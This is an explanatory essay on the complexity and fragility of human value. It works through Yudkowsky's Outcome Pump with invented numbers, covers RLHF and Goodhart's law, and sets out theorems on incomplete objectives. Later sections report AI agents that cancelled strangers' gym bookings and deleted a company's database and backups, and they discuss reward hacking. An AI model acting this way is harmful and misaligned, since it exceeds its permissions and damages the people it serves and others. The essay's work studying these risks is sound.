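# The hidden complexity of wishes and the fragility of value, now that machines learn human concepts

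## What is the dispute about?

The complexity and the fragility of human value are two claims about how hard it is to tell a powerful machine what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for both in essays from 2007 and 2009. He argued that human wants are too intricate for any short description to capture, and that a powerful machine pursuing a slightly incomplete description could create a future people would find worthless. Machines have since learned many intricate things from examples, including faces and common sense, and critics conclude that they can probably learn human values in much the same way. Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument reply that even a very good copy of a human concept can still fail once something searches hard for whatever scores highest on it. They add that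 a machine may know what people value and not act on it.

The everyday version of the problem is older than either essay. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* opens with "DWIM", a command on old Symbolics Lisp computers that was short for "Do What I Mean". A user typed it after an error, and the machine guessed the intended instruction, surprisingly often correctly. The task was easy because a programmer at a keyboard could have meant only a few things, and a wrong guess did little harm. Yudkowsky had in mind machines that could misread an instruction in far more ways and had far more power to act on the misreading.

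### The main texts

- 24 November 2007: Yudkowsky publishes *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay built around the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs.
- 29 January 2009: Yudkowsky publishes *Value is Fragile*.
- 31 August 2022: Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, publishes *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), in which she compares learning values with learning faces.
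- 5 October 2023: Matthew Barnett publishes *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, in which he suggests that a language model could serve as the statement of human values.
- May 2024: Yudkowsky adds a note to the top of his 2007 essay, objecting to the way people were reading it.

The dispute continues. In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky had just published with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a forum post, goes further and claims that most thinking about AI risk from before about 2022 rests on a premise that no longer holds, that nobody could convey their values to a computer at all.

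Some researchers have become much less worried. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The article also quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman.

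### Targets, proxies and pressure

An objective function is a rule that gives every option a number, so that a machine can choose by comparing numbers. A satnav, for example, calculates the driving time for each route and picks the shortest. A utility function gives numbers to outcomes in general, with larger numbers for outcomes the chooser likes better. When the outcome is uncertain, the standard method is to multiply the number for each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A route with a 90% chance of taking 20 minutes and a 10% chance of taking 60 has an expected time of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes, so a satnav that minimizes expected time chooses it over a road that always takes 25. Grace defines a utility maximizer as something that always does whatever maximizes one particular utility function, given its beliefs about the world. She points out that no physical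 system quite manages this, because the calculation is intractable, but much of the theory in the dispute concerns machines that come close.

A proxy is a measurable target used in place of what someone wants. Schools want pupils to learn, but nobody can measure learning directly, so schools use exam marks. Marks track learning fairly well when nobody is trying hard to raise them. Once a school's funding depends on marks, teachers drill past papers, and marks can rise even though pupils learn no more than before. Goodhart's law says that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once somebody optimizes it.

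How badly a target stops tracking what people want depends on optimization pressure, which is how hard a process searches for options that score high on the target. Grace illustrates this with ways of keeping a room at 68 degrees. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off applies very little pressure. A cleverer one also opens and closes the windows. At much higher pressure, she imagines a system that upgrades the house, buys research, influences the owner's culture and builds a vast mining empire. The target stays the same, but the search can reach a wider range of strange options, which cause most of the trouble in Yudkowsky's examples.

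Yudkowsky's first claim, complexity of value, is that any full description of what people value must contain a great deal of information, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. His reference article *Complexity of value*, last edited in 2016, limits this claim to an AI that has to do the right thing without looking at humans any further once its makers have finished it. His second claim, value fragility, is that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimized to the extreme would be bad by the other's values. Complexity does not entail fragility. A recording of a symphony takes up a lot of data, but a few wrong notes do it little harm. Simple things can also be fragile, as when a short door code fails because of one wrong digit.

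### Writing a rule and learning one

Suppose a programmer wants a program that spots cats in photographs. A handwritten rule might start with pointed ears, whiskers and four legs. But that rule misses a curled-up cat whose legs are hidden and mistakes a fox for a cat, and each repair calls for another. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects many photographs labeled "cat" or "not cat" and writes a procedure that slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, to reduce its errors. The result is a rule that nobody wrote and that nobody can simply read off the numbers. For this reason, the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes modern AIs as "grown, not crafted".

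The cat is a stock example in this dispute. MIRI's researchers used it in their 2017 technical agenda, in a passage that Barnett quotes. They wrote that directly programming a rule for recognizing cats is implausibly difficult, but that a system can learn to identify them from training data, and that perhaps machines could learn values the same way. So the older camp already expected machines to learn much of human morality rather than have somebody program it line by line, and worried about what else could go wrong.

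A learner can pick up a feature that merely accompanies the intended one. If every cat in the collection sits on a sofa, the program may learn to recognize sofas. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with moral values. The experimenters showed language models examples of a user's choices in which each value always came with a particular style of writing, so that kindness always appeared in formal prose and fairness in casual prose. They then offered new choices in which that pairing no longer held. A model that had learned that the user cares about kindness should still pick the kind option, whatever its style. The nine models chose by value only 30% of the time on average, which is worse than chance, according to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *Do LLMs learn our preferences or just our behaviors*. They chose correctly when told which option embodied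 which value, so the failure was not due to ignorance of kindness. However, the experimenters created the confusion on purpose and gave the examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to how often real training goes wrong.

### The systems in question

A generative model produces samples that resemble its training data. After training on a large collection of portraits, it will draw portraits of people who never existed. A classifier scores how well an input fits a category, as a spam filter does with email. In one design of image generator, the generative adversarial network, engineers train the two together. The classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A generative model's output is normally fairly typical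 of its data, but a classifier will score any input, including one unlike anything in its training data.

A language model is a generative model for text. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word of a message contains a small one. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It produces whole paragraphs by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. It is trained to predict the next fragment across an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people praising, blaming, comforting or complaining about one another. Models presumably learn about human values this way, because it is hard to predict how a quarrel continues without some grasp of what the people in it care about.

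A language model straight from this training continues text, which is not the same as being helpful or polite. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where "reinforcement learning" means training by trial and reward. It commonly runs like this:

1. People read pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer.
2. Engineers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that A should win about 88% of the time.
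3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

In the last step, engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Researchers also use KL divergence as a rough measure of how much a model has been optimized.

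In RLHF, the reward model is a proxy learned from examples, and the final step applies optimization pressure to it. When a model finds a way to score high that its designers did not want, researchers call this reward hacking. Even before optimization, what a rater prefers on reading two answers may differ from what the rater values on reflection. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in treating human preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets for a machine.

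### Knowing, stating and pursuing

People on both sides often conflate three questions. Can a machine know what people value? Can we obtain an explicit statement of those values that is safe to optimize? Can we make a machine pursue them?

A house-sitter who has known a family for twenty years can tell whether they would rather lose the roses or the vegetables in a drought, so in the ordinary sense she knows what they value. Writing all of it down is a separate task, because her note would have to work for a stranger who follows it to the letter, with endless energy and no sense of when to stop. She might easily leave out something that had never seemed worth mentioning. Whether she gets up at six to water anything depends on her own motives, not on what she knows or has written down.

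Yudkowsky and Barnett disagree less than their tone suggests about whether machines can understand human values. In his note of May 2024, Yudkowsky says it is obviously false that he thought superintelligent machines would have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. Barnett begins his post by begging readers not to think that he accuses MIRI of that view. The progress was still news to the wider field. According to Transformer, the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating in 2019 whether anyone would ever get AI to understand human values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who recently left a job in AI safety, now says that models trained on human text understand them "fairly innately". Yudkowsky took this understanding for granted in a superintelligence, but ordinary language models showed a fair degree of it much earlier than he expected.

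Stating human values requires more than a system that has the knowledge somewhere inside it, since such a system, Barnett observes, might lie or stay silent. He means a function that gives the value of any outcome, in a form that people can consult and could connect to a machine. Producing this function is the problem of value specification, or value identification, and he thinks language models are on the way to solving it. The dispute then depends largely on how accurate the function has to be. Barnett's standard is the judgement of an ordinary person. Being "safe to optimize" may require a higher standard, because a function can agree with ordinary judgement on every familiar case and still go wrong on cases that nobody has ever judged, and a strong optimizer will seek out those cases if they score well.

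Understanding what people value is also different from pursuing it. A confidence trickster understands his victim's hopes very well and has no wish to fulfil them. In an April 2022 LessWrong thread, *Fragility of value vs LLMs*, one participant said the hard part was getting the understanding into an optimization process, rather than the understanding itself. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that human concepts might get tangled up in an AI's drives, but deny that the result would be a good set of drives.

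The answers may well differ, and one question could be solved before another. Decent people pursue good ends without having written a full statement of them, so a training method might conceivably produce a machine that does the same. Equally, someone could write a flawless statement and a machine could still have other aims. A sensible answer to a moral question from GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that prompted Barnett's post, is strong evidence that the model has learned something about what people value. It is weaker evidence that anyone could safely optimize its answers, and the two sides disagree about whether it is evidence of the model's motives at all.

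## What does the Outcome Pump thought experiment show?

The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin. If someone points the pump's sensors at a coin, specifies heads and tosses it, the coin comes up heads, because the machine undoes every toss that comes up tails. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if the specified outcome is too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before that outcome happens.

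The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. Suppose the pump resets time in 99% of cases when the coin shows heads, and in 1% of cases when it shows tails. Heads had a 50% chance and avoids a reset 1% of the time, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The weight of tails is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, an outcome's final probability is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it was beforehand) multiplied by its chance of acceptance, which is one minus the chance of a reset.

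The same setting lets a user ask for as much of something as possible without knowing what the maximum is. Yudkowsky's example is a mysterious machine that spits out money. The user might set a reset chance of 99.999999% for a $10 payout and 99.99999% for $100. The pump would then keep a $10 outcome one time in 100 million and a $100 outcome one time in 10 million, so the larger payout gets ten times the boost.

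### The mother in the burning building

In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The user is in a wheelchair and cannot go in, but has an Outcome Pump. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the software identify the body attached to them, and chooses her distance from the centre of the building as the target. The farther away she is, the lower the chance of a reset.

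Then the gas main explodes. The blast tears the building apart and throws the mother's shattered body high into the air, rapidly away from the centre. This outcome scores very well on the target the user chose.

The pump has a safeguard, an Emergency Regret Button. With every wish, the pump is nearly certain to reset any future in which the user presses the button, which should rule out anything that would upset the user enough to press it. The user has barely started to reach for the button when a burning beam falls out of the sky and crushes them. Nobody presses the button, so the pump doesn't reset that future. The button press was a proxy for the user's disapproval, and it stopped tracking disapproval once the user was dead.

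Yudkowsky then supposes that the user had foreseen the explosion and added a patch that makes a reset almost certain if the building's materials spread over too large a volume. This time the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck, which leaves her outside an intact building.

### From patches to a whole morality

Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds: those you can safely tell "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those too weak or stupid to matter much, and those for which no wish is safe. He puts the Outcome Pump in the third group. A human neighbour who heard a cry for help might rescue the mother or pretend not to hear, but would never think of blowing up the building.

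His argument for this verdict runs roughly as follows:

1. People do not consider plans that they would reject outright, so a wish sounds safer to them than it is.
2. The pump can arrive at any physically possible way of meeting the target as written, including the ways that nobody considered.
3. A patch against one of these ways records one more of the user's judgements about what is bad.
4. The user cannot predict which judgements will be needed, because there are too many possible routes to the target.
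5. Therefore the list of patches keeps growing until it contains everything the user cares about. In Yudkowsky's words, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

Yudkowsky uses a case from biology to support the claim that people overlook solutions they would reject. Some early biologists, among them Wynne-Edwards and Allee, thought that if evolution favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to hold back from breeding. When experimenters imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Animals that ate others' young left more offspring than animals that held back from breeding. The biologists had thought only of the solution they would have chosen themselves. This is only one case, but most people who have drafted a contract or a set of school rules will recognize the mistake.

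The growing list of patches has a real-life model in the Open-Source Wish Project, a website whose contributors tried to write wishes without loopholes. Version 1.1 of its wish for immortality includes protection from any illness that causes disability or pain for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. Yudkowsky imagines the same people wishing to get the mother out of the building, but not by exploding it, nor by crumbling its walls so that it no longer has an outside, nor by waiting for a worker to carry out her body after the fire.

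He compares this to programming a calculator by listing sums one at a time: fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one, and so on. Nobody could finish that list, but a few lines of code can replace it because addition has a short rule. A long list of patches therefore does not prove that human values are complex, since the patches might also follow from a short rule that nobody has noticed.

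Yudkowsky also needs the claim that people value many separate things which do not reduce to happiness or to leaving descendants. He supports it mostly with a series of questions about what the user would want. The user wants the mother alive, but also unburned, and preferably not traumatized by a purple monster that bursts in and grabs her. A wormhole that drops her on a desert island is better than death but worse than having her home among her friends. Losing the family dog to save her would be sad but acceptable. Would a convicted murderer's death be acceptable, and would it matter if he died trying to save her? What if saving her meant losing every copy and memory of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor? It is hard to think of a short rule that would answer all these questions as a thoughtful person would, which makes the claim plausible but does not prove it.

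### Finite but not small

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description, makes "short rule" precise. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, because a short program can print 1 a million times. The first million digits of pi look random but also have very low complexity, because a short formula generates them. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because without a pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the record itself. The exact length depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the description. No general method finds the shortest program, so people can show that something is simple by writing a short program for it, but can rarely prove that it is complex.

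Yudkowsky applies this to all the judgements a person would make about possible outcomes. A brain is finite, so some finite program would reproduce them all, but it would be too long to guess, like the contents of a national telephone directory. He makes a similar point with chess, where a programmer could not store a move for every position. Programmers instead have the machine look ahead for positions that lead towards checkmate, and they can define checkmate in a few lines. If Yudkowsky is right, human values have no equivalent of checkmate, and the goal itself takes a long description.

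In a 2024 comment under the essay, Yudkowsky suggested that a machine's preferences might need a few tens of thousands of bits of information about human values, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He stressed that the exact figure hardly matters, and that the problem would be about the same for anything between a hundred bits and a billion. At 30,000 bits, the description would take up less than four kilobytes, or about two pages of plain text. Two pages are easy to store, but somebody has to know what to write on them, because even a hundred bits set at random would all be right only once in about 10^30 attempts.

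The estimate is a guess, as he more or less admits. He also says that the essay is only about how much information has to go in, and doesn't claim that putting it in is difficult. The essay leaves open the possibility that people could do so by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

### An example with numbers

Whether the pump blows up the building depends on quantities that the story leaves out. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that, without the pump, the mother's chances are:

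- Rescue: 1 in 100. She ends up alive, 30 metres from the centre.
- Fatal fall: 1 in 1,000. She ends up 10 metres from the centre.
- Explosion: 1 in 1,000,000. Her body ends up 150 metres from the centre.

Otherwise she stays inside, and the pump always resets. If the pump is equally likely to accept every exit, the weights are the priors. They add up to 0.011001, and rescue accounts for 0.01 of that, or about 91%.

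Suppose instead that the chance of acceptance rises tenfold for every 20 metres. An outcome at distance d gets a boost of 10^(d/20). The rescue's boost is 10^1.5, or about 32, so its weight is 0.01 × 32 = 0.32. The explosion's boost is 10^7.5, or about 32 million, so its weight is about 32. The explosion now has 99% of the probability.

| How acceptance depends on distance | Rescue | Fatal fall | Explosion |
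|---|---|---|---|
| Any exit counts equally | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| In proportion to distance | 96.7% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| Tenfold per 40 metres | 88.4% | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| Tenfold per 30 metres | 49.5% | 1.1% | 49.5% |
| Tenfold per 20 metres | 1.0% | 0.01% | 99.0% |

In every row except the first, the target is her distance from the centre, and "farther is better" describes all four. They differ in how steeply the pump rewards distance. Without the pump, the rescue is 10,000 times as likely as the explosion, but the explosion takes her 120 metres farther. If the reward grows tenfold every 30 metres, the extra distance multiplies the explosion's relative odds by exactly 10,000, making the two outcomes equally likely.

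The row for acceptance in proportion to distance doesn't fit the story well, because on these numbers the mother would probably have been rescued. The money machine example is consistent with a proportional rule, since a payout ten times as large was ten times as likely to be accepted, and the user could have rewarded distance in the same way.

Under the steepest rule, a patch helps very little. Suppose the user forbids explosions, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a dam bursts and carries her body 250 metres away. The flood's weight is about 3,200, which is 10,000 times the rescue's. It would have outweighed the explosion too, even before the patch. The steeper the reward, the more improbable the events the pump can produce, and a user is unlikely to have thought of those.

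The Regret Button does somewhat better. Suppose the user would press it after any death, but in one explosion in a hundred the debris kills the user first. Only those explosions escape the reset, so the explosion's effective prior falls to one in 100 million and its weight to 0.32, the same as the rescue's. The button cuts the chance of an explosion from 99% to about 50%, but every remaining explosion also kills the user.

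### Would some pumps be safe?

One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay argues that firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions hurl people out of them, so the pump will cause an explosion only if the user's settings favour it very strongly. He concludes that the only unsafe wishes are those that were very unlikely to come true anyway. Several other commenters have made similar objections.

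He gives two settings. In the first, the pump accepts any future in which the mother is more than 100 metres away five seconds from now, and resets 99.9999% of the others. No firefighter can carry anyone that far in five seconds. With the invented one-in-a-million chance of an explosion, the probability of a blast is about one half. In the second, the deadline is 20 minutes and the pump resets only 99.9% of the other futures. Suppose an ambulance has taken her away by then, whether she was rescued or fell to her death. The probability of rescue is then about 83%, and that of a fatal fall is about 8%. In most of the remaining cases she is still in the building. The probability of an explosion is below 0.01%.

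If a pump is at most a thousand times as likely to accept its most favoured outcomes as its least favoured, it can raise the odds of one outcome against another at most a thousandfold. An event that starts out at a million to one against would still be at least a thousand to one against. Penalties for moving away from ordinary behaviour, such as the KL penalty in RLHF, rely on much the same idea.

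So "no wish is safe" is too strong as a statement about every possible setting of the pump. An 83% chance of rescue is hardly safe in the ordinary sense, but the mother had a 1% chance without the pump, and one commenter says he hopes he would use it if he had no other way to get her out. Another points out that adding conditions makes a wish safer. If the user asks for the mother to be alive, uninjured, of sound mind and not moving fast, an ordinary rescue soon becomes the most likely way to satisfy the whole list, which is much shorter than a complete morality.

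The objection is weaker for unlikely outcomes, which are the main things people would want a pump for. If the chance of a rescue were one in a billion, a thousandfold push would leave her in the building, and a push strong enough to get her out would also be strong enough to cause the explosion. Yudkowsky says his warning applies especially to wishes that are longer-term or wider in range than this one. His claim holds up well for very ambitious wishes stated in terms of something crude like distance, but badly for modest wishes where the good outcome is also the most likely way to meet the target.

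The commenters also disagreed about where the prior probabilities come from. The objection depends on their resembling ordinary experience, in which fire crews are common and exploding buildings are rare. One commenter replied that the pump would draw on physics itself and favour whatever needs the smallest disturbance of matter, perhaps a slight local heating that sets off a chain reaction in the gas. Another thought that small disturbances would more easily corrupt the pump's sensors, or nudge a firefighter's brain so that the crew set out earlier. He added that the fault would then lie partly with the machine, for sampling from such a bizarre distribution, and less with the wish. The disagreement can't be settled because the pump is imaginary, but it shows that whether a wish is safe or deadly can depend on the prior probabilities.

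Some commenters proposed a cleverer wish, which leaves out the scanners and the photograph and has the pump reset until the user, satisfied with the result, types in a long password. This wish is very short, and it draws on all of the user's morality because the user judges the result. It seems quite good for rescuing the mother, but it fails when a good outcome is less likely than a false approval. If a good outcome has a one-in-a-trillion chance, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a strange stroke or a man with a gun makes the user type the password anyway, false approvals will outnumber real ones by about 1,000 to 1. The user may also approve of something whose bad effects appear only years later.

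Yudkowsky argues that a genie is safe only if it shares all of the user's criteria for judging outcomes. The user would then not need to word a wish, because the genie would already be trying to do the right thing. One early commenter doubted that even this genie would be safe, because people's judgements work tolerably well on the options they have usually had but may pick out worse things from a much larger range. Taste, for example, was a fair guide to healthy food until manufacturers could search thousands of recipes for the tastiest. Another commenter thought the standard was too high. A genie that wrongly chose a 201-year life with a 21% chance of a painful death over a 200-year life with a 20% chance would barely disappoint anyone, whereas one that granted long life by turning the wisher into a fungal colony would have got an easy question wrong.

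### What the story assumes

The pump doesn't understand language, so the user has to express a wish through scanners and a distance. It has no judgement and doesn't learn from examples of good and bad rescues. The user writes the target by hand, in a hurry, and gets one attempt. Yudkowsky insists in his May 2024 note that the story contains no AI. These choices isolate the question of how much a target has to contain when the machine can't fill in what the target leaves out.

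They also remove the precautions that people normally take with a powerful helper. One commenter suggested asking the genie to describe its plan first. A genie that was merely clueless would mention the explosion, and the user could tell it to think again. The pump has no plan to describe, since it only lets things happen and resets. Others replied that a superintelligent machine might have plans too complicated for people to follow, or might leave the important part out of its description. Those worries are reasonable, but they concern a different kind of machine, and the story of the pump is no evidence for them.

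Machines that take instructions in ordinary language can still produce results like the pump's. Schneier and Raghavan's 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies* describes an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Another agent hit a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often agents do this. Unlike the pump, the gym agent had a command of human language, and if someone had asked it beforehand whether it was fair to cancel a stranger's booking, it would quite possibly have said no.

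## In what sense is value fragile?

The rescue in the burning building goes wrong because the user's target leaves out nearly everything the user cares about. *Value is Fragile*, which Yudkowsky published fourteen months later, concerns a mind that has human values almost right. He argues that any future not shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals, reliably and in detail, "will contain almost nothing of worth". The system must also inherit what he calls metamorals, presumably the standards people use to revise their morals.

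Yudkowsky would be happy with a future that doesn't look human, even a galaxy of strange beings whose pursuits he could never understand. But he thinks such a future will come about only if something that wants variety and discovery builds it. Otherwise he expects a future like one built by a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that always does whatever produces the most paperclips.

Yudkowsky's examples each take a full set of human values and remove one. Without boredom, a mind might find the best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about good feelings but not about what they refer to would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. Conversely, a machine might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he admits he doesn't know whether that is possible.

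The essay argues mostly from these examples. Yudkowsky writes that the full defence relies on about three quarters of his earlier posts, and that he will just deliver the conclusion. Grace objects that the examples are rather special ways of being "slightly different".

Yudkowsky writes in the essay that "not every single blow will shatter all value", only that more than one possible blow will. People often remember the essay as making the stronger claim that any small error ruins everything, and he has encouraged that reading elsewhere. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone starts to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value that results "falls off rapidly". Surely that depends on the mutation, since changing one byte might alter the last decimal place of a number or delete a whole term.

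### Three ways to be slightly wrong

Extreme optimization for what Carlsmith calls a "slightly-wrong utility function" may or may not ruin the future, depending on what "slightly wrong" means. Suppose a machine has one unit of resource to divide between two goods, x and y, and the true value is √(x × y). An even split is best and gives a value of 0.5.

**Deletion.** If the target omits y, the machine spends everything on x, and the value is √(1 × 0) = 0. As x's share of the resource grows past half, value falls slowly at first. 60% of the best possible value remains when the share is 0.9, about 20% at 0.99, and about 6% at 0.999. A machine that stopped at 90% of the highest possible score would do tolerable work.

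The total loss comes from multiplying the two goods. If value were √x + √y, putting everything into x would keep 71% of the maximum, and if it were x + y, leaving out y would lose nothing. The boredom example depends on something like multiplication, because in it a wonderful experience without variety is worth nothing. Some people would say that a perfect day repeated forever is worth a good deal, though less than it might have been. Human values probably include some goods whose absence removes only part of the value and others whose absence removes all of it, since a life without music can still be good, but it is hard to see how a life without consciousness could be.

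The model also assumes that x and y compete. If every unit of x brought half a unit of y with it, spending everything on x would be the best choice anyway. Many things people care about rise together in ordinary life, so an incomplete target can work well. A more capable machine is more likely to find a way to get one without the others.

**Reweighting.** Suppose the target includes both goods but gives x too much weight, so that the machine splits the resource 0.6 to 0.4. The value is √0.24, or about 0.49, a loss of 2%. A split of 0.7 to 0.3 loses about 8%, and 0.8 to 0.2 loses 20%. The curve is almost flat near the best split, so small errors cause very small losses, although doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. If the values of the goods are added instead, a slight change of weights can shift the whole resource from one good to the other, but the loss is still small because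 the two were nearly equal in value.

**A stray term.** Finally, suppose the target is correct except that it adds 0.001z, where z is something people don't care about. At everyday amounts, such as z = 1, nobody would notice the error. But if one unit of resource can produce 10,000 z, using it that way adds 10 to the target, while the best mixture of x and y adds only 0.5. The machine therefore puts everything into z, and the resulting value is zero.

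| Error | What the machine maximizes | What it buys | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | √(xy) | x and y equally | 100% |
| Reweighting | x^0.6 × y^0.4 | 0.6 of x, 0.4 of y | 98% |
| Deletion | x | only x | 0% |
| Stray term, one unit buys 400 z | √(xy) + 0.001z | x and y equally | 100% |
| Stray term, one unit buys 10,000 z | √(xy) + 0.001z | only z | 0% |

The switch comes at 500 z per unit of resource. Below that rate the stray term does no damage, and just above it value drops from its maximum to zero. Better technology can cause this drop without any change to the target. The drop is this large only if the stray term keeps growing. If the term stopped increasing at z = 100, the machine would use 1% of the resource on it and value would fall by only 1%.

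If a target's score is within some small error ε of the true value for every possible outcome, the outcome the machine picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This is because the best outcome scores at most ε too low, and the machine's choice scores at most ε too high. The target with the stray term doesn't meet this condition, because its error is 0.001 at z = 1, where people have seen the outcomes, but 10 at z = 10,000, where they haven't.

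Stray terms can arise from confusing means with ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a terminal goal, worth a large reward M, with the help of an instrumental goal that should be worth nothing in itself. Reaching the terminal goal commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the target also gives a small reward for the instrumental goal, the agent can average M/20 per step by staying at the instrumental goal. If a full cycle through the terminal goal takes 100 steps (an invented figure), it earns only M/100 per step, so the agent never pursues the terminal goal.

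*Deletion*, *reweighting* and *stray term* don't cover every kind of mistake. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes tests of nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. Some involved misweighting, as when a traffic planner cares about both journey times and the acceleration that raises carbon emissions, but gets their relative importance wrong. Others used the wrong metric for the right concept, or measured it over only part of the area that mattered. Measuring only part of the area is close to deletion, because the target leaves out whatever happens elsewhere.

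### When does an omission become a disaster?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out conditions for the deletion case. In its model, the world has L features and a human wants more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. The human gives a robot a target that includes only some of the features, and the robot keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

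Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to raise an included one. They add that this outcome may not be bad, since a minimum can be tolerable.

The stronger theorem concerns unlimited harm. Its condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, and an omitted feature can fall far enough, pursuing any incomplete target eventually takes utility below any given level. Where the condition fails, there is some incomplete target on which the robot can keep improving its score without this happening.

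Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give three assumptions that together guarantee the condition. Each feature contributes separately to utility and to resource use. As a feature grows, the benefit from one more unit of it, relative to the resources that unit uses, shrinks towards zero. Each extra unit also always uses at least some fixed minimum amount of resources. These assumptions are fairly realistic because diminishing returns are common, although separate contributions are a simplification.

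In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The target includes only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two features the target includes.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the lowest value a feature can take, which here is zero. The best possible state has 5 of everything, for a total of 20. The robot ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the two omitted features, for a total of about 14.1, or 71% of the best possible utility. If well-being could fall below zero into widespread misery without using up resources, the loss would not be limited in this way.

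One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to have the robot hold every omitted feature constant. Any gain on the target is then a real gain, but they admit that avoiding side effects on a large and unknown set of features is hard. The result also depends on a fixed target, so their other remedy is to let the human replace the target at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot may wreck an omitted feature before the human reacts, and the only safe move is to switch it off at once. If the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough, the human can keep resetting the target to the features that matter most at the moment, and each round improves the outcome. All this assumes that the robot doesn't interfere with the human's ability to change the target.

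So the theorems support the deletion examples when a powerful optimizer has a permanent, incomplete target. They don't cover stray terms, because every feature in the model is something the human wants. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth extends the worry to people, who also pursue proxies, such as GDP in place of welfare. He suggests that the conditions under which maximizing a proxy does harm are a problem for applying decision theory.

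### Wouldn't any clever mind get bored?

A common objection to the boredom example is that boredom is useful. An agent that never tries anything new keeps using whatever method it found first, so any capable mind should develop something like boredom, whatever its goals.

Yudkowsky's answer, in *In Praise of Boredom*, is that an agent can explore without valuing novelty. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a method that makes 100 paperclips an hour. Testing a new method takes an hour, costs 50 paperclips in lost output and has a 1% chance of revealing a way to make 110. With R hours left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 10 × R, so the test is worthwhile only if R is more than 500. As the machine uses up the good ideas, the chance of another improvement falls. If it falls to one in a million, a test pays only when more than five million hours remain. Eventually the machine stops looking and repeats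 its best method for the rest of time. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is his.)

Human boredom works differently, in his account. People don't tire of breathing, or of thinking as such, but they do tire of playing the same level of a video game, and changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't help. They want a steady supply of things to learn for its own sake, even though evolution may have produced the desire because exploring was useful.

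This seems right about a machine with no rivals in a stable world. It is less convincing where competition continues, because rivals keep changing the problem and a mind that stopped learning would fall behind. Even then, competition would reward only learning that helped to win, which might have little in common with art or play.

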